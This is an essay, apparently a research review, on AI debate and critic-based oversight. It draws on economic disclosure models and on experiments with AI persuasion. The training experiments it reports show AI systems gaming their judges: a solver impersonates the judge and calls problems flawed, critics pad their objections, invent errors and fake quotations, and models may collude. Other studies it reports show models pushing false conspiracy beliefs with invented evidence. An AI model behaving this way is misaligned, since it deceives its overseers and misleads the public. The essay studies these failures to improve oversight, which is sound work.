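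*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to an AI system. It measures success by how close the results under a non-expert's supervision come to those under an expert's. Even here, experts are an awkward standard, because reviewing a large program takes a lot of skilled work. When the program does the wrong thing, it can also be hard to tell whether the system misunderstood the request or made a programming error.

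Sandwiching tests whether non-experts using a given technique catch the mistakes that experts catch. It misses mistakes that the experts share, and it requires tasks where people still outperform the model, which are becoming scarcer.

### An opponent nobody has to trust

A judge who listens to two opponents doesn't have to believe either of them. If a lawyer says the other side's contract is a forgery, the judge can look at the signature the lawyer points to. The judge only needs the lawyer to be strongly motivated to expose forgeries.

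Debaters have a dependable incentive to expose each other only if one side's gain is the other side's loss. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may otherwise adopt a policy of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This could happen if both are rewarded when both answers look good, or if both are penalized when the debate is inconclusive.

Ordinary commercial rivalry may not be enough. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, while the rest do so only if its chance of being highly effective is above 50%. Each company can let customers find out whether its drug would work for them, or tell them nothing. The table gives the share of customers who buy from company 1, then the share who buy from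 company 2.

| | Company 2 tells nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 tells nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by telling customers nothing, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 25% when they could have had 34% each by both revealing the facts. This isn't a zero-sum contest, because total sales can vary, but the remedy Gentzkow and Kamenica discuss is to let each company disclose facts about its competitor's drug, which can bring out all the facts. This is a good reason to insist on equal access in the critic test, because an opponent who can only present evidence about its own answer may have nothing useful to say about the arguer's.

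The opponents also need to be about equally strong, as Irving and colleagues required, so that the stronger one can't win while arguing for the wrong side. Kovařík and Carey add that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as Go players do, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. To study the effect of unequal ability, they suggest running two copies of the same debating program with different amounts of computing power.

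### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Economists have worked out several conditions under which a judge can learn the truth from people who don't care about it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties whose information is verifiable, so they can hide facts but not invent them. If the judge is well informed and sceptical, a single party may be enough for the judge to learn the truth.

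Suppose a car dealer has an inspector's rating from 1 to 10 and can choose whether to show it. If buyers took silence to mean an average rating of 5.5, every dealer with a 6 or more would show it. Silence would then mean a rating from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so dealers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs as well. This continues until only a dealer with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing it. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent dealer has a 1, but only if they know that the dealer has a rating and wants to look good.

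Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties doesn't generally make up for an unsophisticated or badly informed judge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. For example, if a rival dealer has the same inspector's report as the seller, the rival will show the buyer every bad rating and the seller will show every good one, so the buyer no longer has to interpret anybody's silence.

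Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asks whether an arbitrator should investigate a dispute alone or listen to two opposing sides. He assumes the arbitrator would on average be as well informed as the parties, and still finds listening to them strictly better. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither side proves its case.

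For example, a tenant says she paid a deposit, the landlord denies it, and both stories are equally likely. If she paid, there is a 90% chance that she can prove it. If she didn't, there is a 50% chance that the landlord can prove she didn't. Neither can forge proof. When neither side produces proof, the odds that she paid are 10 to 50, a one in six chance, so the arbitrator rules for the landlord. This ruling is wrong in 5% of all disputes. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, has to guess in the other 30% of disputes. Those guesses are wrong half the time, or in 15% of all disputes.

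The arbitrator must know which side would be more likely to have proof. An arbitrator who mistakenly thinks the landlord keeps better records will rule for the tenant when neither side produces proof, and will be wrong in 25% of disputes, which is worse than investigating alone.

The working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not. This suggests that having equal opponents matters less when nobody can lie. A well-informed party can still hide things, but the judge can treat its silence as evidence against it.

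Other models are less favourable to opposing parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence each side can find, while an ideal investigator averages all the evidence. The parties have better information, the investigator is neutral, and neither system is better in general.

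Presenting evidence also costs money. In the basic model of *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), both parties know the correct damages but pay a fixed cost to prove them. If the expected award is $100,000 and testimony costs $10,000, the plaintiff testifies only if the correct damages are at least $110,000, and the defendant only if they are at most $90,000. Between those amounts, neither testifies and the arbiter awards $100,000. Letting the parties decide whether to testify works well when the arbiter cares about both accuracy and cost. If accuracy matters much more, the arbiter does better to order one of them to testify.

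*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a party can leave the judge worse off, even when the new party is on the opposite side. In the model, the parties have different pieces of evidence, and each expects the other's disclosures to pull the judge towards the truth on average. A party with fairly good evidence can therefore rely on the other side's disclosures and save the cost of making its own. If hiding evidence costs money instead, an extra party always helps. Anyone designing a debate should therefore make evidence easy to disclose and penalise hiding it.

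### What happens when the parties can lie

Most of these results depend on parties being unable to invent evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) drops that assumption. Two fully informed parties with conflicting interests advise a judge who has to choose between two options. The judge learns the truth if the parties can't lie, but learns nothing if they can lie without penalty, because each party then recommends its own favourite whatever the facts are.

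Vaccari's own model falls between these extremes, because a party loses more by telling a bigger lie. The parties sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate. A judge who hears two incompatible reports knows that at least one is false but can't always tell which, and sometimes chooses wrongly. When the two parties are placed symmetrically, the judge follows whichever report is more extreme. Opposed interests alone are therefore a weak safeguard in disputes where a party loses little by making a false statement and nobody can check it.

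Even a little checking can deter lying. In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, the world is described by a set of numbers, and the judge can check any one of them per debate. If a debater lies about a number, the opponent can point to it, and the judge can check it and penalise the lie. Debaters therefore gain nothing by lying, so Kovařík and Carey analyse only truthful debaters.

Most real claims are too broad to check directly, but opponents can narrow them down, as Bob did with Alice's count of primes. Kovařík and Carey imagine a dispute about whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. An argument about economic policy might never reach anything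 so easy to check.

As the coin puzzle showed, a short debate can fail even with truthful debaters and a perfectly rational judge. The arithmetic is simplest when all the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so on a logarithmic scale the evidence simply adds up. After N arguments from each side,

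final log-odds = starting log-odds + Ev↑(N) − Ev↓(N),

where Ev↑(N) and Ev↓(N) are the combined strengths of the N best arguments for yes and for no. Suppose the odds start even, the arguments for yes multiply them by 8, 2 and 2, and the arguments for no divide them by 4, 4 and 4. After one argument each, the judge thinks yes is 67% likely. After two each, this falls to 50%, and after all six arguments it is 33%. The side with a single striking argument does best in a short debate. The judge does have some protection, because if both sides use their strongest arguments first, each new argument limits how much the remaining ones can matter.

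Some questions favor one debater even when both are equally able. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its main bolts are sound, and each bolt has an even chance of being sound. All ten are sound, but after the honest debater has shown this for five of them, the judge still puts the chance that the bridge is safe at only 1 in 32, or about 3%. The opponent can therefore stall without finding a bad bolt. The opponent may also raise an unlikely problem whose equally unlikely solution takes the honest debater several turns to explain. The judge in these models starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, and Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to later work.

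### Comparing the two standards

The two standards give different results when exposing an argument's flaw requires knowledge that only one of the critics has. Here, the stronger judge is an outside expert, as in a sandwiching experiment, who sees only what the arguer has submitted.

| Who exposes the argument? | Example | Which standard classifies it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A system describes its computer design as secure, but the plans contain a backdoor that any careful engineer could find. | They agree, and both are right. |
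| Only the stronger judge | A hotel manager argues for mixing two cleaning products because each is safe on its own. Another manager sees nothing wrong, but a chemist knows that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. | The stronger judge, because existing knowledge could have corrected the mistake. |
| Only the equal opponent | A drug company shows a regulator three successful trials and leaves out seven failures. An outside expert finds no fault with the three reports, but a rival with access to the company's files produces the other seven. | The equal opponent, because the flaw is in what the company left out. |
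| Neither | An engineer argues that a dam is stable, using readings from a gauge that was faulty when it left the factory. Nobody has any reason to doubt the gauge. | Neither, because both count the argument as sound although its conclusion may be false. |

An overseer with ascription universality would also catch the drug company, since the company knows about the failed trials. But nobody has such an overseer, whereas a regulator can give a rival access to the files. An equal opponent is therefore the more practical standard for most disputes, provided the judge can check the crucial claims. This standard occasionally requires help from outside experts, because a debate between two hotel managers may not reveal chemistry that neither of them knows.

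## What if the critic cannot be trusted?

A judge doesn't have to trust an equal opponent, provided the judge checks what the opponent points out. If the judge doesn't check, a persuasive critic can win against a sound argument, and the critic test then counts that argument as misleading. The opposite can also happen. A misleading argument passes if the critic can't find the flaw, has the same blind spot as the arguer, or has agreed to stay silent. (A deceiver who turns listeners against an honest critic in advance gets the same result.)

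Suppose 30 of 100 arguments are misleading, meaning an ideal critic could expose them. The table shows how four critics with invented error rates would sort all 100.

| Critic | Sound arguments overturned | Misleading arguments missed | Arguments called misleading | How many of those really are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| Persuasive but dishonest | 40% | 0% | 58 | 30 |
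| Honest but often blind | 0% | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| Unreliable in both ways | 30% | 70% | 30 | 9 |

If m is the true share of misleading arguments, a the rate at which the critic overturns sound ones, and b the rate at which it misses misleading ones, then

share called misleading = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a.

Anyone who knew a and b could solve this for m and correct the totals in the second and third rows, but still wouldn't know which of the 58 arguments were sound. The last critic happens to produce the right total, but it overturns 30% of the sound arguments and 30% of the misleading ones, so whether it overturns a particular argument is no evidence of whether that argument is misleading.

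Nobody can measure a and b directly without an answer key, so the best evidence comes from experiments that have one.

### Training a critic against a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation.

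In the baseline condition, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate condition, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. A longer version lets the solver reply to the critic. One model plays both solver and critic, and each player can reason privately before writing. The judge votes eight times on each solution, so if six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

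Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who does no better than chance (the last critic in the table would score 0). The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer with debate, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue.

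The baseline solver had learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. It also declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Two simpler countermeasures, asking the judge to compare two solutions and making the solver number its steps, did worse than the baseline. With a critic present, the solver stopped the impersonation, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

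The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking, and here it made the solver's accuracy collapse. The researchers restored the balance by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, which risked leaving it too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues write in their commentary that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that it had to reject the solution.

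The researchers are not very worried about the critic's honesty as such. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who should make the strongest possible case whether or not it is true. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic may lie as long as the solver improves. In one variation that supports this view, they instructed both players to mislead a weakened judge. Training overrode the instruction for the solver, whose accuracy rose about as high as usual, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge believed them.

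This attitude is reasonable for someone training a solver, but it doesn't work for the critic test. The test labels an argument by the judge's verdict, so a sound solution is mislabeled whenever the critic invents an error and the judge believes it.

The difference is even clearer in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. The solver again became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic would first call a solution correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

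A solver can still learn from such a judge. Suppose the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 85% of correct ones. It then accepts correct solutions three times as often as wrong ones, so the solver has reason to get the answer right. But the judge would be nearly useless for telling which solutions are misleading.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference kept the judge reliable. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, updated all of the models' parameters, and limited the length of the critic's objections.

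### How often do critics object to correct answers?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both kinds of failure in critics without special training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another copy of that model acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged. This critic could say that the answer was correct, unlike the one in the mathematics experiment.

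Critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8–1.7% of all logic cases and 3.0–10.7% of all programming cases. They approved a wrong answer in 7–20% of all cases. The critic test needs these as shares of the correct answers and of the wrong answers, which we can calculate from the published figures:

| Critic / judge | Task | Correct answers the critic rejected | Wrong answers the critic approved | Did debate help? |
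|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 1% | 22% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 3% | 51% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 5% | 27% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 4% | 53% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 16% | 37% | No |

Missed flaws were far more common than invented ones, at least among critics not trained to win. When critics objected to correct programs, it was usually because they had made a mistake while working through the code by hand. One critic left out a line that lowers a counter and concluded that the program would print the wrong number. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. Elasky and colleagues think such errors are rarer on the logic puzzles because a false rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples, whereas a false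 account of a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it.

"Helped" in the table means the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than in a consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. The last two pairs showed no significant difference. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge also checks the critic's claims. In all five pairs, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone can't explain why debate helped in only some pairs.

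In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge often stopped checking once a critic had spoken. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and only 16–31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

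Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found a benefit in five of eight pairings. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop must come from harder questions, since critics tend to fail on those, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly adopting the critic's opinion. If so, the equal opponent has in effect become the stronger judge, and nobody has established that it can be trusted in that role.

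### Rewarding critics for confirming sound work

If critics invent objections because they are rewarded only for objecting, an obvious remedy is to reward them for confirming correct work. Instructions alone aren't enough. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training these critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, and they behaved just like critics told to attack.

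Changing the reward has not worked well so far either. Preliminary debates that allowed a draw did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, by either defending or attacking the solution. This critic improved only slowly, even when the reward was based on the answer key. The same model could learn to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, so the hard part seems to be convincing the judge.

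Elasky and colleagues propose a scheme in which both models lose if they agree on a wrong answer, and neither gains if they agree on a correct one. They have not yet trained models with it. Since the reward depends on the judge's decision, two models that agreed on a convincing falsehood would escape the penalty. Rewards for agreement also bring back the danger of collusion. Kenton and colleagues note that even in theory debate is accurate only when both sides try their hardest to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. Kenton and colleagues hope to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and to keep them that way through training.

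Another option is to check the objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that grades mathematical proofs and is rewarded for matching experts' scores. The model could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the developers trained a second model to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar check reduced invented issues from 19% to 4%. Such a check would lower a, the rate at which critics overturn sound arguments. It wouldn't lower b, because a model that only reviews objections has nothing to review when the critic has missed the flaw.

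### Letting the arguer reply

The stable-reversal version of the definition relies on the arguer's reply to defeat bad objections. In experiments, how much a reply helps has depended heavily on the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the normal judge. Replies made no difference with the normal judge.

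Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without replies in 94–99% of cases. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found in a 2026 experiment with 28 questions that replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The researchers generated many answers, objections and replies and selected the ones that did best with the judge, instead of training the models.

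In the same experiment, selecting the most effective objections barely improved accuracy over using ordinary ones, so critics may not need training. If ordinary critics were enough, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking that comes from training a critic to win. But Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics helped no more than having no critic. As a possible explanation, Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may become useful only after the arguer has learned to get past an untrained one.

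### Blind spots that models share

Several critics should catch more flaws than one. If each critic independently misses half the flaws, ten critics together miss only about one in a thousand. But if all ten miss the same flaws, the extra critics don't help.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they are related or highly accurate. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports in its research review that, in one collection of 71 models, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

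The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions. A correct answer loses a majority vote if only one model gives it, but the critic test needs only one critic who can expose the flaw, so a varied group could do much better as critics than as voters.

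Using several critics works only if the judge can recognize which objections are sound. Each added critic is another chance for a false objection to succeed. If each of ten critics independently has a 5% chance of talking the judge out of a sound argument, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding critics also reduces missed flaws only to the extent that the critics miss different flaws.

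A critic from a different developer isn't necessarily more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking system in which two models propose evidence and a third, the auditor, decides what that evidence establishes. On 300 claims, replacing the auditor with a larger model or one from another family did not make the system's certified verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

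Song (2026) had more success by combining reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which tested them on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may have been a better reviewer.

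A model is particularly likely to miss errors in its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to check answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even though it wasn't told whose they were. When a model had to start again without seeing the proposed answer, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases.

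The models did better when they had a narrower question. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that solved the problem afresh. The same model made the original error and checked it, so a critic can sometimes get around its own blind spot if the dispute depends on something it can observe.

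Researchers can also estimate b without an answer key by planting known errors like Song's in otherwise ordinary arguments and counting how many the critic exposes. The estimate will probably be too optimistic for arguments by capable models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions, and found that errors by stronger solvers were harder to detect. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

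## Can a skilled persuader move people either way?

If a judge always sides with whoever spoke last, any critic could reverse the verdict with one reply, so the single-reply version of the critic test would classify every argument as misleading. The stable-reversal version gives the arguer the last word, so it would classify none of them as misleading. Both results would depend only on the speaking order, not on the content of the arguments.

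The critic test therefore needs judges who are easier to talk out of a bad conclusion than out of a good one. Experiments in which an AI system tries to change people's minds give some idea of whether people are like that. The AI in these experiments is a strong persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of human persuaders that included professional canvassers and coached debaters.

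### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people with a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes. Afterward, the participant rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always defending a false conclusion.

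The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost no safeguards, and the other two used the standard version. In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Study | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for / against |
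|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| 2. Standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| 3. Accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the theories or against them. Participants even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. These studies had no comparison group without persuasion, but in earlier experiments of this kind, beliefs hardly changed after a conversation about something else.

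Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard arguments against it moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because the average starting point was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise that far.

The accuracy rule in the third study removed most of the misleading effect but left the corrective effect about as strong as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't. It often began these conversations with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this by choosing suggestive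 facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. In the first two studies, too, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

This suggests a useful rule: critics who may use only accurate claims should overturn fewer sound arguments. However, this model had only been given instructions, whereas the critics in the mathematics experiments had been trained to win, and the researchers did not preregister the third study. The rule also won't stop an arguer from misleading a judge by omission. Preventing this requires an opponent who can supply the missing context, like the rival with access to the drug company's files.

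### Newer models and public statements

The fourth study used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against one. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the three models that followed the instructions, the one with the lowest share of false claims was the most persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false and it raised belief by 23 points, while 89% of Gemini's were false and it raised belief by 16.

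Participants in this study also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After a model argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

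The difference also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false, since it could damage their reputation. If so, asking judges for a verdict they would defend in public might make them harder to mislead. But the same caution could also lead judges to favor a respectable falsehood over a disreputable truth. Nearly all the theories in the study were both disreputable and false, so the results can't show which of these qualities made people reluctant to share them.

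The definition also depends on the judge, and people varied in how easily they were moved. The researchers estimated the gap between where a person's belief would end up after arguments for a claim and where it would end up after arguments against it. The gap was 39 points for the quarter easiest to move and 17.5 for the quarter hardest to move. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move.

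### From shifted beliefs to reversed verdicts

In the first study, the average belief started at 55 and either rose to about 69 or fell to about 43. This shows that a model can push undecided people either way, which is easier than reversing a verdict they already hold.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reversals directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer.

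In the third of their four experiments, the last conversation was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In that conversation, the advisor, GPT-4.5, always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received no feedback on their earlier answers, it persuaded 38% of those it had advised correctly in all four earlier conversations and 48% of those it had advised incorrectly in all four, not a significant difference. The researchers estimated that fewer than 3% would have switched by chance.

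Feedback made a large difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of them at the end, while one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Feedback requires an answer key, so a judge deciding a question that nobody can check is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

These judges were much better than one who always sides with the last speaker, but a critic with no good case could still persuade about 40% of them to abandon a correct answer. The definition has a threshold p for how often the verdict must change, and for judges like these the single-reply version would need a p well above 40%. The stable-reversal version could use a lower p if a good reply to the critic restored most of the correct verdicts, but the experiment did not include such replies.

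### The missing arm

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closer, because people who had heard a model argue for a theory then received a correction. In the first study, the correction lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

This looks like the result the critic test predicts for a misleading argument, but the correction had several advantages that an ordinary critic lacks. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. A new model that could see the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions then rebutted the false claims, and the first model had no chance to answer.

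Nobody tried to reverse the effect of the accurate conversations in the same way. In the fourth study, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. But the correcting model was used to rebut false claims, not to argue for the theory. So we don't know whether the corrections worked because the first argument was misleading or because people tend to believe whoever speaks last, especially after a warning that they have been deceived.

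An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by treating true and false conclusions the same way. The questions Jones and colleagues used would be suitable because they have an answer key and participants would suffer little harm from being wrong about them for ten minutes.

| Group | First conversation | Second conversation | Third conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argues for the false answer | Opponent argues for the true answer | First arguer replies |
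| 2 | Argues for the true answer | Opponent argues for the false answer | First arguer replies |
| 3 | Argues for the false answer | Unrelated topic | Unrelated topic |
| 4 | Argues for the true answer | Unrelated topic | Unrelated topic |

Participants would give a verdict after every conversation. The arguer and the opponent should be copies of the same model, with equal space and the same rules about inventing evidence. Neither should see the other's private instructions. Groups 3 and 4 would show how often verdicts change without a reply. Before the second conversation, the researchers could warn a random half of groups 1 and 2 that the first speaker might have deceived them, to measure the effect of the warning. Everyone would learn the correct answers at the end.

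Suppose the opponent reverses 60% of the verdicts in group 1 and 50% in group 2. The single-reply version would be nearly useless, because its results would be almost the same for true and false answers. But if 45% of the verdicts in group 1 stayed reversed after the first arguer replied, and only 10% in group 2, the stable-reversal version would separate misleading arguments from sound ones fairly well. If the two figures were still close together, letting the arguer reply would not have solved the problem.

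### Does truth have an advantage?

Without that experiment, the best indirect evidence is whether a lone persuader does better when arguing for the truth.

One view is that people respond to evidence, and that true conclusions usually have more of it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They studied 2,193 people who leaned towards a theory or were undecided, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's messages, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments.

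The less hopeful view is that people respond to anything that looks like evidence, because they can't check it during a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, but 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

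The false claims don't seem to have made these models persuasive. For a given number of claims, models that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A model pressed for more facts may run out of accurate ones.

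*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied. In the United States, models could move people towards either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the effect was strongest on people who had opposed the candidate. David Rand, who worked on both projects, said "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

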